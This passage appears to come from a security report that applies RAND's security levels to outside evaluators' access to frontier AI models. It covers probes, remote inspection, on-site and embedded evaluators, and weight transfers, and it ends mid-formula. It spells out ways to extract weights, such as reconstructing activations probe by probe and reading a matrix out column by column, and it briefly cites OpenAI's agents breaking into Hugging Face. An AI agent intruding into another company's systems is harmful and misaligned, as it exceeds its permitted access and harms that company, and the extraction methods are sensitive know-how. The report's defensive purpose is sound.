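A linear probe multiplies a layer's activations by a list of numbers and adds up the results to give a single score. If the developer returns only this score, the researcher gets less data than a text answer would contain. But a researcher who chooses the probe can make it pick out one activation, then change the probe and repeat the prompt. After 16,000 probes, the researcher has all of that layer's activations for one token. Summaries therefore also need a limit on total bytes, since a limit on the size of each reply wouldn't prevent this. The total limit works because the 16,000 scores take up 32 KB, as much as the activations themselves.

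Training a sparse autoencoder is harder to fit within such a limit. If training took a billion tokens of activations from one layer, an invented but modest figure, the researcher would have to download 32 TB. The developer could train the autoencoder on its own server instead. The finished autoencoder would take up about 10 GB if it had 160,000 features and two lists of 16,000 numbers for each, so it would be better to leave it on the server and return only the features it finds.

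### RAND's rules for interfaces

The activation figures can be used to check how RAND's interface rules would affect this kind of research. At SL3, authorised people may use the weights only through a permitted interface, for which RAND suggests three designs.

One design offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as difficult to abuse. For ordinary use, a function takes text and returns tokens or logits. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers could use one function that runs the model forward from its inputs to its final layer and another that carries gradients back from the final layer to the inputs. Both work on the model as a whole and don't expose the layers in between. RAND warns that a function can be dangerous even if it never copies the weights. A function that returns one weight per call would reveal all of them if someone called it often enough. A function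 that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the loss would do the same, because the user could define the loss to equal one of the weights. By the same reasoning, a function that returns unlimited activations would probably fail the review.

Another design lets people run any code but limits the output, for instance to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. RAND's example is a server with one connection for uploading code and data and another that returns at most 400 KB per hour. The example reflects how slowly people read, which RAND puts at about 100 bits per second. A limit of 400 KB per hour allows 3.5 GB of output a year, or 0.35 percent of the size of a one-terabyte model.

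RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output per month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. These figures don't fit the 1 percent limit, because one researcher could take 12 GB a year, or 1.2 percent of a one-terabyte model, and 50 researchers could take 600 GB a year. If the useful part of the model is only a tenth of its full size, as RAND advises developers to assume, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in two months, compared with more than eight years using one account. As with query accounts, the quota also needs a limit on the total output across all accounts.

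The third design puts the weights on a network with no outside connections. Researchers must work there in person. They may run any code and look at unlimited output, but nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. The protection depends on how little people can remember or write down. RAND considers this design promising for the most flexible work, though it costs more and is harder to scale.

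At SL4, RAND extends the output limit to every continuous connection out of the protected setup, which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. Hardware has to enforce the limit, for example through cables with limited bandwidth, so that an intruder can't switch it off in software. RAND suggests limiting total output per year to 5 percent of the size of the weights, but says more research is needed to set the figure. All interfaces must also go through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and supports only simple requests for inference and, where necessary, training. RAND doesn't include reading activations among these requests. A developer could perhaps add a fixed set of probes, but a researcher who wants to design new experiments every day would find such an interface hard to work with.

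At SL5, research that needs direct access to the weights moves to a completely isolated network. RAND expects this to include some interpretability research. Several people have to review anything that leaves the network, and no more than 50 GB may leave per month. Over a year, this is 12 times what the SL4 example allows for a one-terabyte model, so the protection comes as much from the reviews as from the volume limit. For models in use, RAND proposes tamperproof devices that hold the weights and support only inference and limited fine-tuning. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and listed how to stop extraction through gradients and inference results as an unsolved problem.

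### The dispute over output limits

Some experts called output limits highly effective and others called them useless and harmful, possibly because they had different work in mind. The table applies RAND's example limits to the one-terabyte model used above. The last two columns are calculated from RAND's figures.

| Limit | Data allowed | Tokens with full activations | Tokens with one probe score |
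|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's quota (SL3) | 1 GB per month | 312 per month | 500 million per month |
| 400 KB per hour (SL3) | 3.5 GB per year | 1,095 per year | 1.75 billion per year |
| 5 percent of the weights (SL4) | 50 GB per year | 15,625 per year | 25 billion per year |

These limits would barely affect a researcher who compares probe scores, but one who downloads full activations would use up a month's quota on a page of text. At 400 KB per hour, the activations for one token would take eight hours to download. RAND acknowledges that developers may need new tools to communicate more efficiently and to keep researchers from using up a quota by accident.

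The claim that limits are ineffective also has some basis. RAND thinks it is unclear whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, and it warns that limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. One researcher's quota would be enough to copy a 5-gigabyte model in five months. Limits on volume also do little against an attacker who only needs to copy a narrow skill. But they make stealing all of a very large model slow and easier to detect, which is why Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth.

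### Remote inspection systems

Researchers already inspect large models remotely, although the systems with published results serve models whose weights are public. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented example. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared US research service, runs the models, and researchers write their experiments with the NNsight software.

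A researcher writes ordinary Python code to specify which activations to read or change. Before any of it runs, NNsight turns the code into a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, and sends the graph to NDIF. The server inserts the operations into the model's own computation, runs both together, and returns only the values that the researcher has marked for saving. The system has served Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it splits across many GPUs. According to the National Deep Inference Fabric's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, researchers can also use OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and have other models loaded on demand.

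Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed this way of working on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Communication delayed activation patching by about the same amount for models of every size. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, patching was faster through NDIF than on the researchers' own computing node. Researchers using NDIF also didn't have to wait for a model to load, because the models were already running.

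They also compared NDIF with Petals, which splits a model across volunteers' computers. With Petals, a researcher has to download activations, change them locally and send them back. NDIF makes the change on the server and can return a single measurement, such as the difference between two scores. The two systems were about equally fast for ordinary use, but NDIF was much faster for patching. For this type of experiment, sending less data saved the researcher time and would also improve security.

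NDIF's built-in protections, though, are meant to stop researchers who share a model from interfering with each other, not to prevent theft. Researchers can change a copy of the parameters without affecting anyone else, but a copy of a secret matrix would be as useful to a thief as the original. The experiment graph can use all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations for handling data, so a researcher could set a layer's inputs one position at a time and save the columns of its matrix. One large matrix is 0.54 GB, which would take nine seconds to download at 60 MB per second, the speed of the network in the Petals comparison. NNsight also needs a version of the model without its weights on the researcher's computer, which would reveal a closed model's architecture.

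Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could technically use their approach while keeping parameters secret. That may be right, but a company would have to restrict which operations can access the weights and what researchers may save. The benchmarks measured speed, not resistance to theft. Tlaie and Farrell cite NDIF and NNsight as evidence that outsiders can study large models without compromising sensitive information. But the models on NDIF are public, so their example shows that the research method works, not that it keeps weights secret.

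Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon for inspecting models remotely. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the running model to be safe from the others. This is expensive. Giving outside researchers the same access would also raise the code environment problems described under fine-tuning and create more running copies of the weights to protect.

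In a European pilot, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025, *eDIF*) set up an NDIF-compatible service at a university in Ansbach, Germany, and gave 16 researchers from seven countries remote access for about six weeks. The service ran on eight GPUs and offered GPT-2 and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Use rose to more than 700 requests a day. About half of the users estimated that it saved them 10 to 30 percent of their time, although few participants gave feedback.

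Downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes, which users named as one of the service's main problems. They asked for compressed outputs, analysis tools that run on the server, and a way to select the strongest activations and probe them in one step. All of these would reduce the data that leaves the server, so a developer worried about theft would have good reason to provide them. Training sparse autoencoders remotely was also difficult because the service had no built-in support for it. When the pilot ended, user roles and quotas were still only planned. This was reasonable for public models, but a closed developer would need both before giving anyone access.

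As published, neither service would meet RAND's SL3 rule on code near the weights. Both use PyTorch and Ray, and eDIF adds several other outside packages to handle requests and store data. The pilot also had occasional crashes when a model ran across several GPUs and the software tried to access shared parameters. These crashes illustrate why RAND wants such code to be small and simple, though a crash doesn't mean that weights leaked.

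### Confidential computing and secure enclaves

A permitted interface can fail to protect the weights if an attacker controls the machine it runs on. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running a program inside a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a part of the hardware that the machine's operator and other software cannot read. The developer stores the weights encrypted, and they become readable only inside the enclave.

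RAND sets four conditions for using enclaves at SL4:

- The enclave has to resist physical attacks.
- The key that decrypts the weights has to originate inside the enclave and never leave it.
- The enclave may run only specific programs that the developer has audited and signed.
- Those programs may return only the model's response, not weights, keys or anything else.

Taken literally, the last condition rules out returning activations. A developer could sign a program that returns probe scores or a few selected activations, but this would go beyond what RAND describes. The developer could also sign a general program that runs any experiment graph, so that researchers wouldn't need a new signature each time. The audit would then have to cover everything such a graph could do, including reading out a matrix column by column. An enclave wouldn't prevent this, because it stops the machine's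 operator from looking inside but doesn't restrict what a signed program returns.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a promising and important next step, though they disagreed much more about output limits. In mid-2024, RAND described the technology as feasible in the near term but not ready for production, and noted that existing versions for GPUs had no protection against physical attacks. This is a serious weakness against states, some of which could get a person into a data centre or tamper with equipment before delivery. The research on leaks between GPUs mentioned under fine-tuning doesn't show that an attacker could read a model's weights inside an enclave, but an enclave designer would have to rule out similar leaks.

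To support their hopes for enclaves, Tlaie and Farrell cited Slalom, a system for running neural networks in trusted hardware that Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh described in 2018, when models were far smaller. Tlaie and Farrell gave no figures for how much an enclave would slow down a model with billions of parameters. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues noted that secure enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time. The 2026 work on Intel's secure hardware, mentioned under fine-tuning, protected a single adapter, which is much easier than protecting a frontier model spread over many GPUs.

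On this evidence, confidential computing in 2026 is a useful extra layer of security but not yet a proven basis for giving outsiders deep access to a frontier model. Before relying on it, a developer would need to know how much it slows down a model of that size and whether it withstands an attacker with physical access.

### How far deep access can go without exposing weights

The argument that access to model internals is safe is strongest when the developer runs the analysis on its own server, returns small results and limits their total size. Even if a researcher found an unexpected way to encode weights in those results, the limit would keep the theft slow. Software can enforce the limit at SL3. At SL4, the developer would need hardware to enforce it, because the states that SL4 is meant to stop might take over the software.

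Unlimited access to activations is much harder to defend, because a developer can keep the parameters on its servers and still return enough data for someone to calculate them. Letting researchers change activations, or choose the gradients that enter a layer, makes that calculation even easier. A developer could reduce the risk by offering fixed types of patching and steering rather than allowing researchers to set any value at any point in the model.

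A developer could also test its interface before using it with a secret model. RAND's SL4 benchmark already includes continuing research into attacks on interfaces to the weights, and teams that try to extract the weights. Such a team could put a public model such as Llama 3.1 405B behind the interface, give attackers the same permissions and quota as an evaluator, and compare whatever they recover with the published weights. This would measure how much the interface leaks without risking any secret weights.

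## What on-site access exposes

A restricted interface controls what a researcher can take out of a model, but not what they see and hear in the developer's offices. On-site access removes some ways of attacking a researcher over the internet, but it brings someone from another organisation close to the developer's staff, screens and machines.

### Network paths that on-site work removes

A remote evaluator connects from a computer and a network that the developer doesn't manage. An attacker can break into either, or copy the API key that the evaluator's programs use. If the account works only on a terminal in the developer's building, a thief in another country can't do much with a stolen password. On-site access also keeps transcripts and measurements on machines that the developer monitors.

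RAND follows the same reasoning at SL5, the top of its scale. The isolated network that holds the weights has outside connections only for uses critical to production, and people do all other work with the system locally and in person.

Without an outside network connection, attackers depend on what people carry into the building. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 sets of malicious software that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. Isolation also fails by accident. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on classified networks that run automatic tests for leaks.

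On-site access loses much of its benefit if the visitor receives a laptop that also works elsewhere. RAND lists access to devices in other locations as a separate attack vector. A thief can break into an employee's home, and a state can copy a laptop's contents in a hotel room or during an airport inspection. An evaluator who takes the developer's laptop to conferences faces the same risk as an employee who does.

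### Planted devices, open doors and overheard passwords

According to RAND, someone with physical access to a machine can usually get the information on it. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the intruder can install something that records the password the next time a legitimate user logs in. The tools are cheap. An $80 USB drive can type commands into a computer, and a $180 cable with a hidden chip lets an attacker control the computer remotely.

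**Direct physical access** often depends on having a plausible reason to be in the building. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posed as overnight janitors and installed devices that recorded keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A visiting evaluator already has a reason to be there, and an attacker could pose as an evaluator.

**Planted devices** are USB sticks or cables that an attacker leaves for somebody to find and plug in. In 2008, a stick found in a car park on a base in the Middle East infected US Department of Defense computers. A dishonest visitor can leave a stick on a desk, where it looks less suspicious than in a car park, and an honest visitor might plug in one that somebody else left.

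**Eavesdropping** includes listening to conversations, hiding microphones or cameras, and tapping cables. An eavesdropper might intercept the weights as they move between machines, or collect a password or blackmail material. RAND cites a 2023 study in which researchers identified passwords with high probability, at least in some circumstances, from the sound of typing picked up by a phone's microphone. Malicious software on an honest evaluator's phone could capture passwords typed at the next desk in this way, without the evaluator knowing. Keeping phones out of the room would help prevent this, but vetting the evaluator would not.

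### Recruiting or threatening the visitor

An attacker can also use a visiting evaluator to reach the weights. RAND describes five attack vectors that rely on influencing people or organisations, and all of them could involve an evaluator.

**Bribery and cooperation** can work on a target who doesn't know that anything is wrong. The attacker can pay someone to try out a "demo product", and can lie about who he is and what he wants. RAND notes that attackers tailor their story to the target's beliefs, for instance by telling an employee who wants more openness, or slower progress in AI, that the scheme serves that cause. Many safety evaluators probably hold one of these views, which would make it easy to choose a story for them. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who spied inside the US intelligence community for more than a decade, through her opposition to American policy in Central America.

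**Extortion** can begin with a small favour, such as copying one file. The attacker then threatens to report the favour unless the target does more. Criminals can threaten violence, and states can also imprison people or pressure their relatives. An evaluator who would refuse any bribe could still be vulnerable if they have family in a hostile state.

**Candidate placement** means training an agent who then gets a job in the target organisation. Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union inside British intelligence, is RAND's best-known example. Many employers look for similar things, so the agent doesn't have to be trained for one company and could join an evaluation organisation instead of an AI company. This would be easier if the evaluation organisation screened applicants less carefully, and it might give the agent access to several developers.

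**Organisational leverage** works through investments, grants or partnerships. An investor might promote a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access to the developer's systems. A donor to an evaluation organisation might be able to do something similar, but this is an inference, and RAND gives no example of it.

RAND uses **organisationally approved access** to mean an attack vector in which some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly help the attacker, often secretly and sometimes for payment. The term doesn't cover an evaluator whom the developer admits to test a model, though a sham evaluation could be used to hide such a deal.

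### Three kinds of visitor

Employees already expose a developer to most of these vectors, so a visitor rarely introduces a new one. Visitors usually increase the existing exposure, by an amount that depends on their permissions. The table compares three arrangements, with entries inferred from RAND's definitions.

| Vector | Supervised visitor at a locked-down terminal | Visitor with a staff laptop and internal accounts | Visitor whose account can reach the weights |
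|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and extortion | One more target, who can offer only what the terminal shows | One more target, who can search internal systems | One more target, who can help to copy the weights |
| Candidate placement | Possible through the evaluator's employer | Possible through the evaluator's employer | Possible through the evaluator's employer, with the greatest reward |
| Direct access and planted devices | Limited to one room, under observation | Possible wherever the visitor's badge opens doors | Possible, but the account may make it unnecessary |
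| Eavesdropping | Limited to one room | Meetings, screens and messages | Meetings, screens and messages |
| Devices in other locations | None, if no equipment leaves the room | The laptop, at home or while travelling | A laptop that may lead to the weights |

A supervised visitor has less freedom than most employees. An attacker who recruits one still has to get the weights out through the terminal, so the restrictions on query, fine-tuning or internals access determine how hard the theft is. The main added risk compared with an employee is that the visitor works for an outside organization, whose hiring and funding the developer doesn't control.

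A visitor with internal accounts is more like an extra member of staff. An attacker who controls those accounts starts inside the network and can look for exposed passwords or try to gain further permissions. RAND gives the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, where attackers got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of background-check records.

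If a visitor's account can read the weights without restriction, bribing the visitor may be the only hard step in the theft. RAND gives bribery by OC3 attackers a high score (4 out of 5), but attackers can choose whom to approach, so the score doesn't imply that most evaluators would accept a bribe. If one successful bribe is enough, vetting and monitoring have to prevent the theft, because the interface doesn't restrict access to the weights. The same is true of an employee with the same account.

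### Measures by security level

RAND's benchmarks contain few rules specifically for visitors. Most of the relevant measures are for employees, and a developer would have to decide whether to apply them to visitors.

| Level | Main measures that affect people on the premises |
|---|---|
| SL2 | A separate guest network; guest accounts disabled where possible; restricted and logged visits to data centres |
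| SL3 | An insider-threat programme; USB ports disabled for unapproved devices; premises searched for intruders about hourly and for unauthorised devices about monthly |
| SL4 | No digital devices in or near the protected setup that holds the weights; stricter phone bans for guests than for employees; occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone; equipment in the isolated network is inspected about once a week; people who handle sensitive material receive personal protection |

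The SL3 insider-threat programme includes background checks for every employee and extensive screening every six months for those with access to sensitive systems. It also teaches staff to report suspicious behaviour. A US Department of Defense study of convictions for data theft by insiders found that in almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting may work less well for visiting evaluators, because colleagues who have known someone for only two weeks can't easily tell whether that person's behaviour has changed. A visit shorter than six months would also involve only one round of screening, so the initial check matters more.

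Another SL3 rule requires a supplier's security to match the developer's if the supplier's employees could access sensitive material. RAND doesn't say whether an evaluation organisation counts as a supplier. Applying the rule to evaluators would make sense, since an attacker can reach a visiting researcher through their employer, but a small nonprofit might struggle to meet it.

At SL4, RAND suggests that employees might get exceptions to the phone ban, but guests never would. The insider-threat programme also becomes stricter, and for people with direct access to the weights, RAND models it on the US programme for staff who work with nuclear weapons. RAND recommends integrity tests mainly as a deterrent, because it is unclear how well they predict misconduct.

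SL5 reduces the difference between visitors and employees, because everyone must work with the system under supervision. This could conflict with independent evaluation if the supervisor also listened to what staff told the evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A developer could allow these interviews and still supervise every session with the weights, since RAND's rule concerns interactions with the system. Staff might still reveal other secrets in them.

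### What "preventing third-party access" means at SL4

Under the SL4 measure "Preventing third-party access", third parties may never have access to the weights or the protected setup, according to the full wording in RAND's Appendix B. This is narrower than a ban on outside researchers, which the measure's title in the SL4 overview could suggest. Employees must also know how to report suspected illegitimate access, and may have to report it to an outside body such as the FBI if a senior official of the organisation is involved.

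The protected setup is the physically separate environment that stores the weights. When the setup is a whole data centre, RAND counts the developer's own offices as outside it, so a visitor to those offices has not entered the setup. RAND also distinguishes access to the weights from using them for inference, which the SL4 interface still allows.

From SL3 upwards, RAND's benchmarks require that an outside team get employee credentials to simulate an insider, along with any other access or information it needs to test the system's security. This is compatible with the SL4 rule if the developer lets the testers try to break into the protected setup but doesn't give them access to it, though RAND doesn't say this explicitly.

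The SL4 rule therefore clearly excludes a visitor whose account can read the weights. It doesn't exclude someone who works in the offices with internal accounts that can't reach the protected setup. It may also allow a supervised visitor to use a terminal that sends requests through the SL4 interface, but not one inside the protected setup.

These rules could keep outside researchers from studying model internals at SL4. At SL3, a developer can let people study the weights freely in an isolated room, and the rule doesn't mention third parties. At SL4, outsiders couldn't use the same room if it gave direct access to the weights. RAND doesn't define "third party", so a developer might argue that a vetted evaluator on a temporary contract counts as staff. That would satisfy the wording, but an attacker could still reach the evaluator through their original employer.

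### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise during training or internal use. As an example, it cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by sending prompts.

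In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment. The table shows the on-site and embedded arrangements announced by the end of November.

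| Developer and evaluator | Scale | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | Company hardware, office space and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Relevant code, datasets and training results; queries to unfinished versions of models | Agreed questions, models and periods; approved employees only |
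| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Evaluations carried out after training |
| OpenAI and METR | Two planned assessments | Outputs of training checkpoints, and training and monitoring records | The first phase covers one large training run |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Embedded interpretability researchers | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's platform | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

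Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. According to CNA, METR's team can use systems roughly equivalent to those Anthropic's risk assessment teams use. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, outside the excluded categories, Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

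METR's team at Anthropic thus resembles the visitor with a staff laptop and internal accounts. Whether it can reach the weights depends on what Anthropic's own risk assessors can do. Withholding the architecture gives only limited protection because stolen weights may reveal it. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access at Anthropic, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrower assignment. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic had also named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but CNA reported in October that every partnership except METR's was at an early stage, with more limited access.

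OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and the protocols include a secure on-site environment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the resources, which include model checkpoints (copies of the weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can send queries to checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, so the list does not imply permission to hold the weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes similar terms for METR, which may sample a checkpoint's outputs.

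Goodfire's work combines on-site and internals access. If its platform runs beside the weights, the developer also has to apply the SL3 restrictions on outside code. If the platform receives only selected activations, the limits on those activations matter more than where Goodfire's staff work.

The length of a visit also affects how effective the benchmark's measures are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. Both stays are shorter than the SL3 interval between extensive screenings. With monthly searches for unauthorised devices, Transluce's team could leave after only one search.

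Critics consider OpenAI's terms too restrictive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who isn't on the approved list. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

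In an earlier investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, documented the Hugging Face incident for a report in August 2026. Tom's Guide names the investigators but doesn't give their terms of access, so the case provides no evidence about the security of on-site accounts. METR proposes conducting such investigations by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying training conditions, none of which requires a copy of the weights.

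### What a visitor can carry away without the weights

OpenAI's restrictions on conversations and messages make more sense as protection for algorithmic insights than for weights, because they do little to stop someone from copying terabytes of data. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this knowledge. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five categories of attackers.

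A visitor can pick up an insight from a conversation or a visible screen. At the reading speed RAND gives, 100 bits per second, a person can take in 45 kilobytes in an hour, or roughly 7,500 words. That could be enough to explain a new training method. Reading one terabyte of weights at the same speed would take about 2,500 years. Limits on output and bans on USB sticks can therefore protect the weights very well without stopping a visitor from leaving with a valuable idea.

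Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. This is an average for the field, and much of the progress was public. But if a visitor learned secret techniques equivalent to eight months of progress and passed them to a rival, the rival could in principle reach the same performance with half the computing power.

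The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all attackers, from OC1 to OC5, but in the framework for weights, bribery becomes a concern only at SL3. The two categories aren't identical, and in their findings on insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also stress employees who accidentally reveal things in casual conversation. Still, even an amateur may learn something by talking to a visitor who can't copy the weights. A framework for weights alone therefore understates what on-site access exposes, especially at the lower security levels.

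Compartmentalisation, the main principle for protecting insights, means dividing information so that few people know the whole. An embedded evaluator's work can conflict with this. Apollo's pilot covers training, evaluations and internal deployment, because dangerous behaviour may appear in any of them. In a strictly compartmentalised company, an evaluator working across all three might know more than most employees, and would be a more attractive target for a spy. Restricting the evaluator to approved contacts and limiting internal messages would reduce this danger, but would also make it harder for the evaluator to discover problems that nobody thought to mention.

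METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence that evaluators see valuable secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That explanation comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in redacting broadly. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Redaction keeps the information out of the public report, but the evaluators still know it, and someone could bribe or threaten them for it later.

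A developer may choose different levels for its weights and its insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protection of the weights as a foundation and add measures for insights. ISL3 adds formal data classification and its own insider-threat programme. At ISL4 and ISL5, the measures include shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. An evaluator from another organisation who visits several developers and publishes the results would find it hard to work under such restrictions.

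## What handing over a copy of the weights exposes

With the other four access tiers, the developer keeps the weights and decides what may leave its systems. With weight transfer, someone else makes that decision. A researcher with an ordinary copy can run any experiment on it, including those an interface would block, and a thief who reaches the copy doesn't have to get past an interface either.

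RAND's example interface for SL3 returns at most 400 KB per hour, so an intruder would need about 285 years to move one terabyte of weights through it. If the same weights are stored on a laboratory's server, an intruder can copy them over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours.

A second copy also gives attackers a second target for every attack vector in RAND's catalogue. They can bribe the recipient's staff, phish its administrators, break into its building or tamper with its software. If the recipient is in another country, that country's government can reach the copy too. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

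### How a copy gets away

**Additional copies** include deliberate ones, such as backups, and forgotten ones, such as a temporary copy that a researcher never deleted. A laboratory that receives a model may well create both. For example, if it puts the weights on shared storage, copies them to the machine with the GPUs, makes a compressed version for quick tests and backs up the original overnight, it has turned the one copy it received into four. Compressing a one-terabyte model from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduces it to 250 GB, which fits on a portable drive.

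In RAND's examples, thieves stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records of 17.5 million people, and a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street with confidential security plans on it. The main system's defences protected neither device. The SL1 benchmark doesn't stop a recipient from keeping weights on laptops. SL2 confines weights to servers but allows untracked copies on the internal network if each copy meets SL2's other rules. SL3 is the first level at which researchers can't make another copy themselves.

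**Misconfigured storage** can expose the weights without any attack. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public because an access token for its cloud storage gave wider permissions than intended. RAND also cites a database of more than 20,000 US data breaches, of which over 11 percent involved an organisation unintentionally disclosing its own information.

**Interception in transit** is easier to prevent. The SL1 benchmark requires encryption when weights cross an untrusted network, and SL2 forbids sending readable weights over any public or unencrypted channel. If the encryption is sound, an eavesdropper can't use the file without the key. But if the developer emails the key to the recipient, anyone who can read the recipient's email can get it too.

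At SL5, an ordinary transfer is barely possible. Any storage device that leaves the isolated network can hold at most 1% as much data as the full weights, and the monthly limit is 50 GB. Sending a full set of weights totaling one terabyte would therefore take at least 100 devices and 20 months. RAND makes an exception only for weights that leave inside a sealed device.

**Vendors with access to information** are a danger even if they work on a separate network. The recipient of a transfer resembles such a vendor, and it has vendors of its own, such as a cloud provider or an IT contractor. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other organisations, through one of Okta's vendors, and gained access to 366 companies. RAND's SL3 rule on suppliers would therefore require a developer to check the recipient's security and, by the same reasoning, the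 security of anyone else the recipient gives access to the weights.

**Copies kept after the work ends** are hard to deal with because a developer can't recall a file the way it can close an account. The recipient may promise to delete the weights, and may sincerely believe it has, while a backup survives. RAND notes several cases of companies disposing of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. Hurel and colleagues include time-bound access among the principles behind their recommended controls, but with an ordinary copy, the developer has to rely on the recipient to observe the time limit.

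### The rule of the less secure holder

RAND's warning about less secure copies leads to a simple rule, although RAND doesn't state it in this form. If a system is only as secure as its weakest path, then after a transfer

S = min(D, R, T)

where D is the developer's security level, R the recipient's and T the level of the delivery between them. The copy is only as safe as the less secure holder allows, and an insecure delivery can lower the level further.

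The table compares two hypothetical cases. A developer at SL3 securely delivers its weights to a laboratory at SL1 in the first case and to one at SL3 in the second. The entries follow from the definitions of the levels.

| Attacker | Before the transfer | Laboratory at SL1 | Laboratory at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | No likely path | No likely path | No likely path |
| OC2 | No likely path | Gains a path | No likely path |
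| OC3 | No likely path | Gains a path | No likely path |
| OC4 | Has a path | Gains an easier path | Gains another path of similar difficulty |
| OC5 | Has a path | Gains an easier path | Gains another path of similar difficulty |
| Level of the whole system | SL3 | SL1 | SL3 |

A professional criminal working alone has a realistic chance of stealing the weights from the SL1 laboratory. The SL1 benchmark requires a second login step, but this is usually a text message or an app, which the phishing services mentioned earlier can defeat. The criminal can then log in as a researcher, find the file and download it. The developer may have hardware keys, output limits and an insider-threat programme, but these don't protect the laboratory's server. A disgruntled member of the laboratory, who now has access to the weights, could also steal them. SL1 requires a log of who opened the weights, which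 may identify the thief afterwards but doesn't stop the theft.

Sending the weights to the SL3 laboratory gives no new category of attacker a way to steal them. But few small evaluators could reach SL3 by following RAND's benchmark, because it calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of the organisation's headcount if that is larger. An evaluation organisation with 40 employees would need the equivalent of 24 security staff. It could hire a contractor, but would then have another vendor to protect against.

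The transfer also conflicts with the developer's own SL3 benchmark, even if the laboratory is equally secure. RAND allows authorised copies only within the access control system, and several people, including a key executive, must first approve each one. It also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A developer could try to satisfy these rules by managing the laboratory's machine. But at SL4, the ban on third-party access rules out handing over a readable copy.

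The rule also means that a very secure recipient can't make up for a weak developer. If the SL3 developer sends a copy to a facility at SL5, an OC4 attacker can still steal the original.

### More holders and more time

Two holders at SL3 still make an SL3 system, but the weights are more likely to be stolen than with one. If attackers have a probability p of stealing them from the developer in a year and q of stealing them from the recipient, the probability of at least one theft is

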